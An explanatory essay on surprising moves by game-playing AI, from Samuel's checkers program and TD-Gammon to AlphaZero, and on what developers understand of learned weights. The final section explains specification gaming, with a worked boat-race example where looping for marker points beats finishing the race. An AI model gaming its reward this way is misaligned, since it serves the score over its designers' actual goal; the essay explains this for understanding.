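# Surprising behaviour in game-playing AI and what its developers understood

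## What developers know about a system that learns to play

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs for games such as checkers, chess, Go and Atari video games. Researchers have used games as a testing ground since the 1950s because games have clear rules and results that show who played better. Early programmers mostly specified how a program should play, while later ones increasingly wrote programs that learned to play through practice. Both kinds of program have made moves that surprised their developers. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls learning as a student that deterministic machines could never do anything new, and then watching them produce behaviour that "appeared not to have been programmed into them".

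A surprise of this kind sometimes comes from a system that its developers do not understand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing allowed that engineers might build a working machine without being able to describe properly how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. But people who understand a program completely can still be surprised by one of its moves, and a program can play for years without an odd move even though nobody understands it. Telling these situations apart requires knowing what the developers wrote, what training added to it, and which kind of understanding is at issue.

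### What people write and what training produces

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts. Suppose a program keeps a table with one number for every position, a forecast of how the game will end: 1 for a win by X, 0 for a win by O, 0.5 for a draw. This number is the *value estimate*. Finished games get their true result, and every other position starts at 0.5. The program's *policy*, its rule for turning a position into a move, is simple: X moves to the position with the highest number and O to the one with the lowest, with a random move now and then so that unfamiliar positions get a trial. The *reward* is the result of the game. In *self-play* the program takes both sides, and after each deliberate move it shifts the number of the earlier position, s, a little way towards that of the later one, s′:

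V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

With α at 0.1, the value of the position from which X completes a line rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time a game passes through the preceding position, that position's value rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, wins and losses come to affect the values of even the opening positions. The table eventually gives higher values to positions where X threatens two lines at once, although no programmer wrote anything about double threats.

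*Search* is separate from the table. Early in training, the table may still give 0.5 to a position in which O can win at once. A program that relies only on the table may move into that position, but one that first tries each of O's replies will find the loss and choose another move, however wrong the table is. Plaat describes combining a search function with an evaluation function as the standard architecture of game programs since Turing's day. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used it.

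Chess and Go have far too many positions for a table, so developers use a neural network instead. A network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights usually start as small random numbers, which a learning algorithm then adjusts step by step, according to *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019). Developers generally train the network first, then use it with its weights fixed.

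AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind, shows how the parts fit together at full size. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ stands for all the weights, p gives a probability for each move (the policy) and v the expected result (the value estimate). Before each move the program runs a search of simulated games from the current position, steering towards moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The search returns its own set of move probabilities, π, and the program plays from those. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or +1), the learning procedure adjusts θ to reduce

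l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the training loss grows when the value estimate missed the result, the second grows when the policy differed from what the search recommended, and the third discourages large weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the search improves on the network's first suggestions, so new games are slightly better than those already in the training queue. They gradually replace the oldest ones. In chess, a network trained this way from a random start overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, within four hours.

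AlphaZero's developers wrote the rules of the game, the scoring of results, the shape of the network, the learning procedure and the search, but they did not write the network's weights, θ. The 2016 version of Stockfish also contained numbers that automatic tuning had helped to set, but its developers had chosen what each number multiplied, such as material, pawn structure or king safety. They could therefore check how much king safety had contributed to the evaluation of a position, whereas AlphaZero's weights are not labelled with concepts like these.

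Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained small Atari policies that read only the console's 128 bytes of memory, and each still has 13,586 weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that a few screens of code are enough to define and train a strong Go network, and that students learn to understand this code in an ordinary course. Yet nobody they knew could say how the trained network chooses one move over another. They attribute this to how little the skill can be compressed. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, though the game can be played out in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and after any small number of rules the remaining ones still matter a good deal.

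Lillicrap and Kording added that with a suitable intermediate language people might one day write a Go network directly, without training. In a modest example since then, Kundu gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a 9×9 board, and the model wrote the 1.48 million weights of a network that won between 85% and 94% of 128 games against each of three trained opponents. Those opponents were weak, the board is much smaller than the usual 19×19, and the result comes from a single-author preprint.

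### Four degrees of understanding

When developers say they understand a system, they may mean that they can predict its results, which requires only a record of its past results. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, and anyone who knew that could have made a reasonable prediction about the next match without analysing any moves.

Forecasting the moves is harder, unless it includes running a copy of the system, which anybody with the weights can do. Turing pointed out that the starting state and inputs of a digital computer fix all its later states, and that a second computer could work them out. But running a copy only shows the program playing on another machine. Predicting the moves without doing so requires a shorter description of the system, and for a strong player there may be none. The makers of Deep Blue designed its search and evaluation, but they could not have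 named all its moves in advance; otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov without the machine. Failure to forecast moves is therefore weak evidence of ignorance.

Explaining the mechanism means saying which facts about a position the system computes and how those facts lead to the move. Such an explanation can also be used to predict moves in new positions. For example, if the program moved its knight because of a threat to the king, removing the threat should change the move. Lillicrap and Kording found this degree of understanding missing.

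A record of wins is only limited help in foreseeing a program's failures, because the positions it misplays may never arise against ordinary opponents. For this reason, Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish "champion" mastery, which is roughly the ability to win games, from "expert" mastery, which is roughly the ability to play correctly in every legal position. Knowing the mechanism would help developers foresee failures, but it is not strictly necessary, since a tester can find a weakness by chance and learn to reproduce it without knowing its cause.

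These degrees overlap with a distinction from the philosophy of science. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses the opaque systems scientists now depend on and separates three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. For instance, two cosmology packages were meant to compute the same function, and scientists who knew the algorithm discovered errors in the code only when they compared the outputs. Creel's example for run transparency is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the detector's electronics and reading the code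 would not reveal the changes.

Creel also notes that a learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. Developers of a neural network know the first, and at least in a small network they can trace the second by following every multiplication. But they don't know how those steps produce the result, which is a gap in functional transparency. This gap corresponds closely to the missing explanation of the mechanism. Run transparency also matters for games, because the same program with the same weights may choose a different move when it has half the time to search. Explaining one strange move may therefore require the clock and the log of that game as well as the weights.

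### Where a surprise can come from

Creel's scheme sorts what people know about a system. A surprising move may come from outside the system, so the cases also need sorting by where the move came from.

| Source of surprise | What happens | A rough check |
|---|---|---|
| The game or simulator | The rules, or a bug in the software that runs them, make an odd-looking action effective | Any player who learned of the action would profit from it |
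| The reward | The score pays for something other than what its designers wanted | The odd behaviour scores higher than the intended behaviour |
| The search | Calculation reaches a consequence that onlookers had not seen | The move disappears when the search stops earlier |
| The learned weights | Training, or the data used in it, has left a preference or a gap that nobody put there by hand | Different training changes the behaviour while game, reward and search stay the same |

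Only the last row concerns something developers don't know about the trained model. In the first two rows, they overlooked something in their own rules or scoring, or in software they could in principle have read.

One case can have several sources, and the checks will then give mixed results. For example, a bug that awards points involves both the simulator and the reward. Search and weights are particularly hard to separate in a system like AlphaZero because the policy is trained to match the search, so a move that took long calculation to find early in training may later be the one the network ranks first. The same difficulty applies to the best-known surprise, move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because AlphaGo also combined networks with search.

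### Surprise without ignorance

Nim is an example of the first source on its own. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the first player has twelve possible moves. Only one of them, taking 2 from the heap of 3, wins against good play. Most beginners would instead take from one of the larger heaps or remove a whole heap.

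The reason is the *nim-sum*, the binary exclusive-or of the heap sizes. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Their nim-sum has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of ones, so it is 010, or 2. A player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero will win. Any move from a zero position changes just one heap, which makes the nim-sum nonzero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent can never be the one to reach it. From a nonzero position, a player can always restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column where the nim-sum has a 1, and reducing that heap to its own exclusive-or with the nim-sum. Here the player reduces 3 to 1, because the same calculation would increase 4 to 6 and 5 to 7.

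The whole player fits in a few lines of Python:

```
def winning_moves(heaps):
    s = 0
    for h in heaps:
        s = s ^ h
    return [(h, h ^ s) for h in heaps if h ^ s < h]
```

For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it returns the single pair (3, 1). A programmer who knows the theorem has every degree of understanding, because they can use the same rule to predict the result and the move, explain both, and rule out failures. The game itself still surprises beginners.

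Two other programs would make the same move. One would search all 120 positions that can arise from these heaps, without computing a nim-sum. The other would be a network that had memorised this position or learned something close to the rule. (Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style training works poorly on Nim as the board grows.) An observer cannot tell from the move alone which program made it.

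### Three kinds of evidence

A behavioural test presents a system with chosen positions and records what it does. Nim suits such tests unusually well because the theory gives the right answer for every position, and in a small game a tester can check them all. Behavioural tests can establish how strong a system is, prove that a failure exists, and refute a proposed explanation by finding a position where the explanation predicts the wrong move. They are much weaker at confirming an explanation, because different mechanisms can produce the same moves in every position tested. Riis said in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. Creel similarly points out that, on some leading accounts in the philosophy of science, inputs and outputs are not a sufficient basis for an explanation.

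A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen fact from a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. For a Nim network, they might record the activity in many positions, train the probe to report whether the nim-sum is zero, and test it on new positions. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains this information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it to choose a move. A flexible enough probe could also calculate the nim-sum itself from any activity that preserves the heap sizes, so researchers prefer very simple probes and compare the result with a probe of an untrained network. Kundu encountered a similar problem when using a language model as the reader. Claude had to identify the language each of three small text models had learned from the models' weights, and it answered "English" in all 15 runs, though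 only one of the three had trained on English. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the fact may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

A causal intervention changes a network's input or internal activity to test whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. In Nim, the player to move should lose when the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, because the nim-sum is zero. If researchers think they have found the network's record of the nim-sum, they can overwrite it with the record from a winning position. If the value estimate then swings from loss to win, they have evidence that the network uses the record, which a probe cannot provide. The evidence covers only the positions they tried and the part they changed, and the rest of the mechanism may still be unclear. A crude change can also push the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its behaviour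 means little.

A successful intervention also does not show that the part it changed was the only one that mattered. Kundu's clearest example is a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that tended to repeat itself when solving mathematics problems. An earlier team, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had removed a pattern of internal activity that they linked to the looping, and the model's score on a standard test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Kundu's replication, Claude adjusted only the output stage, and the score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. A researcher who had seen only one of these repairs could easily have concluded that the fault lay in the part it changed.

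## Checkers and backgammon, 1950 to 1998

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect or had calculated carelessly. For example, he would assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He thought the objection came from the false belief that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

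Like a beginner at Nim, Turing could have worked out the answer but had not. He also described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He knew exactly how it worked, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it would do. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing also addressed an apparent paradox, that a machine governed completely by fixed rules could change its rules by learning. He answered that learning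 changes only more modest rules, which are valid temporarily, while the rules of learning stay fixed. This is close to Creel's later distinction between the learning algorithm and the learned one.

Turing had little evidence for this in 1950. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. A better test came within the decade from a program that learned to play checkers.

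### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a working checkers program in 1952, completed a learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. He described it in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. Before each move, the program examined its legal moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, usually looking at least three moves ahead. It looked further ahead where captures were pending, up to a limit of 20 moves, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. It then scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

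The score was a weighted sum, which Samuel called a scoring polynomial:

score = piece advantage + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x was the difference between the two sides in one feature of the board, such as the number of kings on central squares. Each c was a coefficient, like a weight in a neural network. Samuel had defined 38 features by 1959. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move it gave a mark to the active feature that had been least useful, and a feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list.

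Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself because it defined the task. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

Samuel trained the program by having it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed the coefficients of its scoring polynomial during the game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's polynomial. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to move it away from a bad set of coefficients.

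Alpha made its corrections by comparing two scores. Suppose it had scored the board at 10 on its previous turn, and look-ahead from the current position gave 14. The difference of +4, which Samuel called delta, suggested that the earlier score was too low. Features that had raised that score needed more weight, and features that had lowered it needed less. The program therefore kept a correlation for every active feature, a running average of how often the sign of its contribution agreed with the sign of delta. To stop a new feature from jumping to the top after one lucky move, the program treated it as if it had already had 16 trials with a correlation of zero, so a single agreement raised its correlation only to 1/16.

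The program then used the correlations to set the coefficients. It gave the feature with the largest correlation a fixed maximum coefficient and set the others by comparison with it. If the ratio of two correlations rounded down to a whole number n, the ratio of their coefficients became 2ⁿ. For example, correlations of 0.42 and 0.12 have a ratio of 3.5, so n is 3 and the first coefficient is 2³, or eight, times as large as the second. Samuel used powers of 2 to spread the coefficients over a wider range. A negative correlation reversed the sign of the coefficient.

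Samuel also printed the leading coefficients after 42 games, and they do not fit this rule. The last column below shows the coefficients the rule would have given.

| Feature | Correlation | Printed coefficient | Size under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combination of mobility and control of the centre | 0.45 | −2¹⁸ | 2¹⁸ |
| Kings on central squares | 0.40 | +2¹⁶ | 2¹⁷ |
| Having "the move", a matter of timing | 0.19 | +2⁸ | 2¹⁶ |
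| Guarded back row, with no enemy kings | 0.14 | −2⁶ | 2¹⁵ |

The printed exponents are close to 40 times the correlation, which makes the differences in weight much larger. Under the rule in the text, the back-row feature would have had an eighth of the leading feature's weight, but in the printed table it has 1/4,096. Readers can find this mismatch by hand, whatever its cause, because the paper names the features and lists their coefficients. The same table gives a guarded back row a negative coefficient, although players ordinarily treat it as an asset. The program had adjusted this coefficient only six times, so an odd value is not very surprising.

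### Twenty-eight games

For the first series of tests, Samuel chose 16 features arbitrarily and gave them equal weights. Over the 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest coefficient, and two regained it with their signs reversed. Ten of them held it during the first seven games, when the program played extremely poorly. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching what observers called "a better-than-average player". Alpha won 16 of the 28 games but lost five of the last seven. Those losses don't necessarily mean the program was getting worse, because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements.

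Samuel concluded that the learning worked and was surprisingly fast, but also erratic, and he traced the erratic behaviour to several causes. When a bad move by the opponent raised the score, Alpha could credit its own features for the rise. It brought in new features too often and gave them leading places on too little evidence. It also tended to credit the position just before a spectacular move rather than the earlier position that had made the move possible. Samuel changed the procedure to address each fault, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warned against a strict comparison, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's polynomial during some of the games.

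Samuel had already traced a less obvious fault, which made the coefficients oscillate in early experiments. The program was comparing each new score with one calculated before the latest correction. Recalculating the old score with the corrected coefficients fixed the problem, which he compared to the instability that a long delay causes in an electrical feedback circuit. He also saw that the procedure could succeed without learning any checkers. It tried to make present scores agree with later ones, and a score that merely counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly because that number never changes. Requiring the score to include a piece-advantage term prevented this.

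After the first 28 games, the program had still not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner, which is a winning position. Another of Samuel's programs, which learned by rote, was better at endings. It stored positions with the scores that look-ahead had given them, so when a new three-move search ended at a stored position, the search in effect reached six moves ahead. Storage alone would not have been enough with two kings against one, because almost every move keeps the win available and the program could move between won positions forever. Samuel therefore reduced the size of a score slightly for every move between it and the result, so that the program preferred quick wins and slow losses. The rote learner played good openings and endings but a poor middle game, whereas the program with the polynomial had weak openings and a good middle game.

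In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, explained the weak endings by pointing out that the checkers machines mostly used the same strategy throughout the game. The strategy's weightings suited a crowded board, where players attack each other's pieces directly, but mattered less on a nearly empty one, where they must manoeuvre into position. This explanation is plausible, although he reports no experiment with separate weightings for the ending. If he was right, the failure came from the form of Samuel's polynomial, and playing more games with the same form might not have removed it.

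### The dispute in *Science*

In his May 1960 *Science* article, Wiener mainly argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and may become dangerous in doing so. He cited checkers programs as evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, and people who had played them said the programs showed originality in both their tactics and the detailed weighting of their strategy. Such programming, he wrote, tends to "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

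Much of Wiener's argument depends on the word "effective". He accepted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built. But a machine works faster than its critics, and they may understand what it did only after the damage is done. He also worried about the purposes machines are given. A machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differed from what a country actually wanted might win on points at the cost of national survival, and understanding its calculations would not by itself correct those rules.

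Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

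Both claims can be checked against Samuel's own program. He put in the features, the piece-advantage term, the look-ahead and the rule for changing coefficients, but not the final coefficients. Many of the signs were wrong at the start of the second series. The program had detected this after 13 or 14 games, and the corrected signs came from those games. Samuel could answer that they followed from his rule, and his wording allows that, but AlphaZero's unreadable weights also follow from rules that its developers wrote. Samuel's principle may well be true of every learning program, but knowing who wrote the rules doesn't establish how much that person understands of the result.

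Wiener's claim is weaker when applied to how the program evaluated a board, where Samuel kept a good deal of effective understanding. He had the program frequently print its leading features and their correlations. He knew what each feature measured because he had defined it, and the faults he identified were specific enough to correct. However, some features had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had found them more or less by accident. He could tell from a large coefficient how the program scored the board, but he still had to ask why scoring it that way won games.

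Wiener was closer to the truth about individual moves. The IBM 704 computer took 7.5 milliseconds to score one board with 16 features, and Samuel usually allowed about 30 seconds a move. In that time the machine could score at most 4,000 boards, and fewer in practice because it also had to generate the moves. A person would have needed days to check those scores by hand. Samuel could therefore know every coefficient and still not foresee the next move, and the surprise would come from the search as well as from what the program had learned. The slowness of checking did no harm in checkers, since Samuel could stop the machine and study the printout for as long as he liked, but Wiener was thinking of cases where nobody has that time.

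Samuel had not changed his mind by the time he wrote *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), where he called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He cited the good that computers had done since, which has little bearing on whether designers understand what a program has learned. His checkers program was an unusually favourable example for his side, since it could learn only by reweighting, swapping and changing the signs of features he had written.

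### A network that taught itself backgammon

Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. About thirty years later, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, did something like this. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program, a neural network that began with random weights and learned by playing itself.

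In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A checker alone on a point is a "blot", and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. A player who takes all their checkers off the board before the opponent has taken off any wins a "gammon", worth double.

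Dice greatly increase the computation needed for deep search. There are 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves on average, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Early versions of TD-Gammon did little more than score the position after each legal move and choose the best. Later versions searched two moves deep. TD-Gammon therefore relied much more on its learned evaluation, and much less on calculation during the game, than Samuel's program or a chess computer did.

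The network took in the number of checkers on each point and passed these figures through a layer of "hidden" units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The outputs, Y, were forecasts of the four results that the network distinguished, an ordinary win or a gammon for either side. Temporal-difference learning is the general name for updates like the one in the tic-tac-toe example. Tesauro's version changes a network's weights where that one changed entries in a table:

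w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Here w stands for the weights and α for a small step size. ∇_w Y_k measures how strongly each weight affected the forecast for position k. λ controls how far back through the game each correction reaches. With λ at 0.5, the position just before the latest move counts in full, the one before that half as much and the next a quarter. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next forecast. The difference in brackets has much the same role as Samuel's delta, but Tesauro used it to adjust thousands of unnamed weights instead of named coefficients.

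At first both sides moved at random, and a game could last for hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Tesauro called it "rather surprising" that the network learned much from this. Within a few thousand games it was hitting blots, protecting its own checkers and building new points. The best network without any expert knowledge had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 training games. It reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had trained on expert games and used features he had designed by hand.

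TD-Gammon added those hand-made features. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. A wiki article, *TD Gammon*, lists 80 hidden units and 1.5 million training games for version 2.1. The strongest program was therefore only partly self-taught, though the simpler network had already learned to play competent backgammon through self-play without expert help.

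### The opening moves

TD-Gammon surprised experts with its first move. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, almost every expert for 30 years had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves a lone checker that the opponent may well hit, but gains a strong point if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers furthest from home higher, with one of them moving from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published the program's analysis favouring the split. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

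The published analysis was a rollout, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. The rollout was imperfect evidence for TD-Gammon's own choices because TD-Gammon played both sides. If it consistently mishandled the positions that follow a slot, the rollout would make slotting look worse than it is. Tesauro noted that imperfect play could distort rollouts, but said that in practice experts had found even weaker programs reliable for most positions. The tournament results are useful here because they came from games between people.

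Those results also help explain why the split surprised experts, who had misjudged their own game. Human players could profit from the move without copying the network, so it was a good move in backgammon as people play it. The network's weights explain why this program found the move, but the move's value did not depend on them. Players could test and adopt it without knowing how the network had come to prefer it.

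A more complicated case came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had rolled 4-4. He hit a blot with one checker, brought another to the same point and used the remaining two moves to take his own 7 point. Three expert commentators approved of the play. TD-Gammon chose the same first half but used the other two moves to advance a pair of checkers from the 21 point to the 17. In its rollout, this play scored nearly a tenth of a point per game better. Tesauro reports that most experts accepted this result, and that players came to think they had underrated the 17 point as a defensive position. However, his evidence in this example is the program's own rollout.

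### What the hidden units showed

Tesauro examined the 40-unit network and found that the weights between the board and the hidden units formed regular patterns of positive and negative values across neighbouring points. He wrote that these patterns corresponded roughly to what a designer might call useful features. In an earlier conference paper, he had written that the hidden units had "apparently discovered useful features". The word "apparently" is fair, because a unit that looks like a blockade detector may do something else in combination with the others, and Tesauro's 1995 article reports no causal intervention that would settle the matter.

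Samuel had named his features before his checkers program used them, but Tesauro had to look for names for the units in his backgammon network afterwards, and those units did not necessarily match any human concept.

He also studied the order in which the network learned. In the first few thousand games, it learned only skills that a linear evaluation could express, such as "blots are bad". In a linear evaluation, each fact about the board adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the rest of the position. With these skills alone, the network already played better than typical beginners. Later it learned that the value of a point depends on where the other checkers are. The 7 point, for instance, is a useful block and landing place early on but a liability once the other checkers are home.

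Tesauro also explained how the program could choose moves at master level even though its value estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, an error large enough to hide the difference between good moves. He argued that the positions a player can reach with one roll are very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the estimates. But this leaves largely unexplained how the network computes the estimates, and Tesauro thought a complete understanding of even the learning process was far away.

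### Why did it work?

The learning process itself came into dispute in 1998, when Pollack and Blair reported in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that they had trained a backgammon network without temporal-difference learning. They began with a champion whose weights were all zero and made a challenger by changing the weights slightly at random. The two played a short series of games, and if the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights moved a little in the challenger's direction. They then repeated the process with a new challenger. This is hill-climbing, a crude optimisation method, but they wrote that "surprisingly, this worked rather well". The network had about 4,000 weights, according to their earlier paper *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, and one might expect that almost no random change to so many numbers would help once the player was reasonably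 good.

If such a crude method could learn backgammon, the learning rule might not explain TD-Gammon's success. Pollack and Blair suspected that the success came from the game itself and from self-play, in which the opponent improves along with the learner. They argued that backgammon has peculiar dynamics that keep self-play from settling into a poor strategy that happens to do well against itself.

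Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, found the result interesting but denied that it matched his. Pollack and Blair's networks typically won about 40% of their games against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program, and 45% on one occasion. Against the same program, Tesauro's 1992 network with 40 hidden units won about 60%, and the one most like theirs, with 20 hidden units, won nearly 56%, or 11 to 16 percentage points more than theirs. He estimated that this gap corresponded to 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

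Tesauro then repeated their experiment, with a small change in the type of random noise, and reached 41% at best. The network's weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With small weights, the squashing in the hidden units has almost no effect, so the network behaves like a linear evaluation. Pubeval is itself a pair of linear evaluations, one for racing positions and one for everything else, and hill-climbing had not equalled it. Tesauro therefore suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game and that temporal-difference learning had gone beyond it. He called this a working hypothesis and left open whether longer training might close the gap.

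His figures make it hard to argue that the two methods performed equally well. It is still unclear why TD-Gammon worked, because hill-climbing also produced a passable player, and something about backgammon or self-play must have made that possible. Tesauro had made much the same point about backgammon in 1995. Dice force a program to meet varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it may see only a narrow range of them and develop a terrible strategy that still works against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Dice also help even randomly played games to end, so the network always gets a result to learn from, and they make the chances of winning change gradually from one position to the next. He guessed that self-play in games without dice would need another source of randomness. AlphaGo and AlphaZero later used self-play in such games on a far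 larger scale.

Tesauro had written TD-Gammon's learning rule and could state it in one line, yet he and his critics disagreed about how much it had contributed. Pollack and Blair tested this by replacing the rule while keeping the game and a form of self-play. Their experiment was on the training, so it could not show what a particular hidden unit in TD-Gammon did, which is the more usual kind of uncertainty about neural networks.

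### Deep Blue's rook move

In an assessment that Tesauro printed, the backgammon expert Kit Woolsey said that the chess computers of the time were tremendous when they could calculate the variations but weak in vague positions. He said TD-Gammon was strongest in vague positions and made technical errors that a person could avoid by counting. IBM's Deep Blue, the most famous of the chess machines, had a mostly hand-built evaluation, but it still produced a move that its opponent's team reportedly misread.

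Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue, in a lost position, moved a rook for no apparent purpose. Kasparov won soon afterwards. His team looked for a reason for the move and found that the more natural one would also have lost, to a checkmate about twenty moves away. They concluded that the computer had calculated that far ahead.

The other explanation comes from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, who gave it to Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). He said a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so a safety routine picked one at random. The designers had seen the bug in testing earlier that year and thought they had fixed it. This is one designer's account, published 15 years after the match, but he was in a position to know. If it is right, Kasparov's team attributed the move to search when it came from a mistake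 in ordinary code, which the designers could correct the next day without investigating anything the machine had learned.

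## High scores by routes nobody intended, 2013 to 2019

The bug that Campbell described was in IBM's own program. In other cases, the learning program worked as designed and the fault was in the game or its scoring. Such cases had more opportunities to occur after 2013, when DeepMind researchers reported a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. Other groups were soon training programs on commercial games that they had not written, with scoring systems meant for people.

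Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 examples from games, robotics and elsewhere.

### How a score and a goal come apart

Suppose a designer wants a program to win boat races. The most accurate reward would be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. But a program that begins by steering at random may never finish a race, so every attempt earns 0 and the program has nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the usual solution of replacing such a sparse reward with one the program can earn more often. Experts typically find the replacement by trial and error. In a boat race, the new reward might be a few points for every marker the boat hits.

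At first the score is a good stand-in for progress, because a boat that hits more markers has usually travelled further along the course. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it may later reinforce behaviour that does so without bringing the boat any nearer to the finish.

A simple example shows how easily this happens. Suppose finishing takes 50 steps, earns a bonus of 100 points and ends the race. Suppose also that the boat can circle off the course and hit a reappearing marker every 2 steps, for 5 points each time.

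finishing: 100 / 50 = 2 points per step

looping: 5 / 2 = 2.5 points per step

Finishing the race takes 50 steps and earns 100 points, while looping for 50 steps earns 125. If a race can last 1,000 steps, looping throughout earns 2,500.

A bigger finishing bonus does not necessarily help. With a bonus of 3,000, a boat that goes straight to the finish earns 3,000, but one that loops for 950 steps and then finishes earns 5,375. A bigger bonus can work if the learning system discounts later rewards, as many do. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward, the original bonus of 100 is worth about 61 points at the start of the race and endless looping is worth about 246. The bonus would have to exceed about 407 before going straight to the finish became the best policy. A designer could work this out beforehand, but would have no reason to choose 407 over 100 without knowing about the loop.

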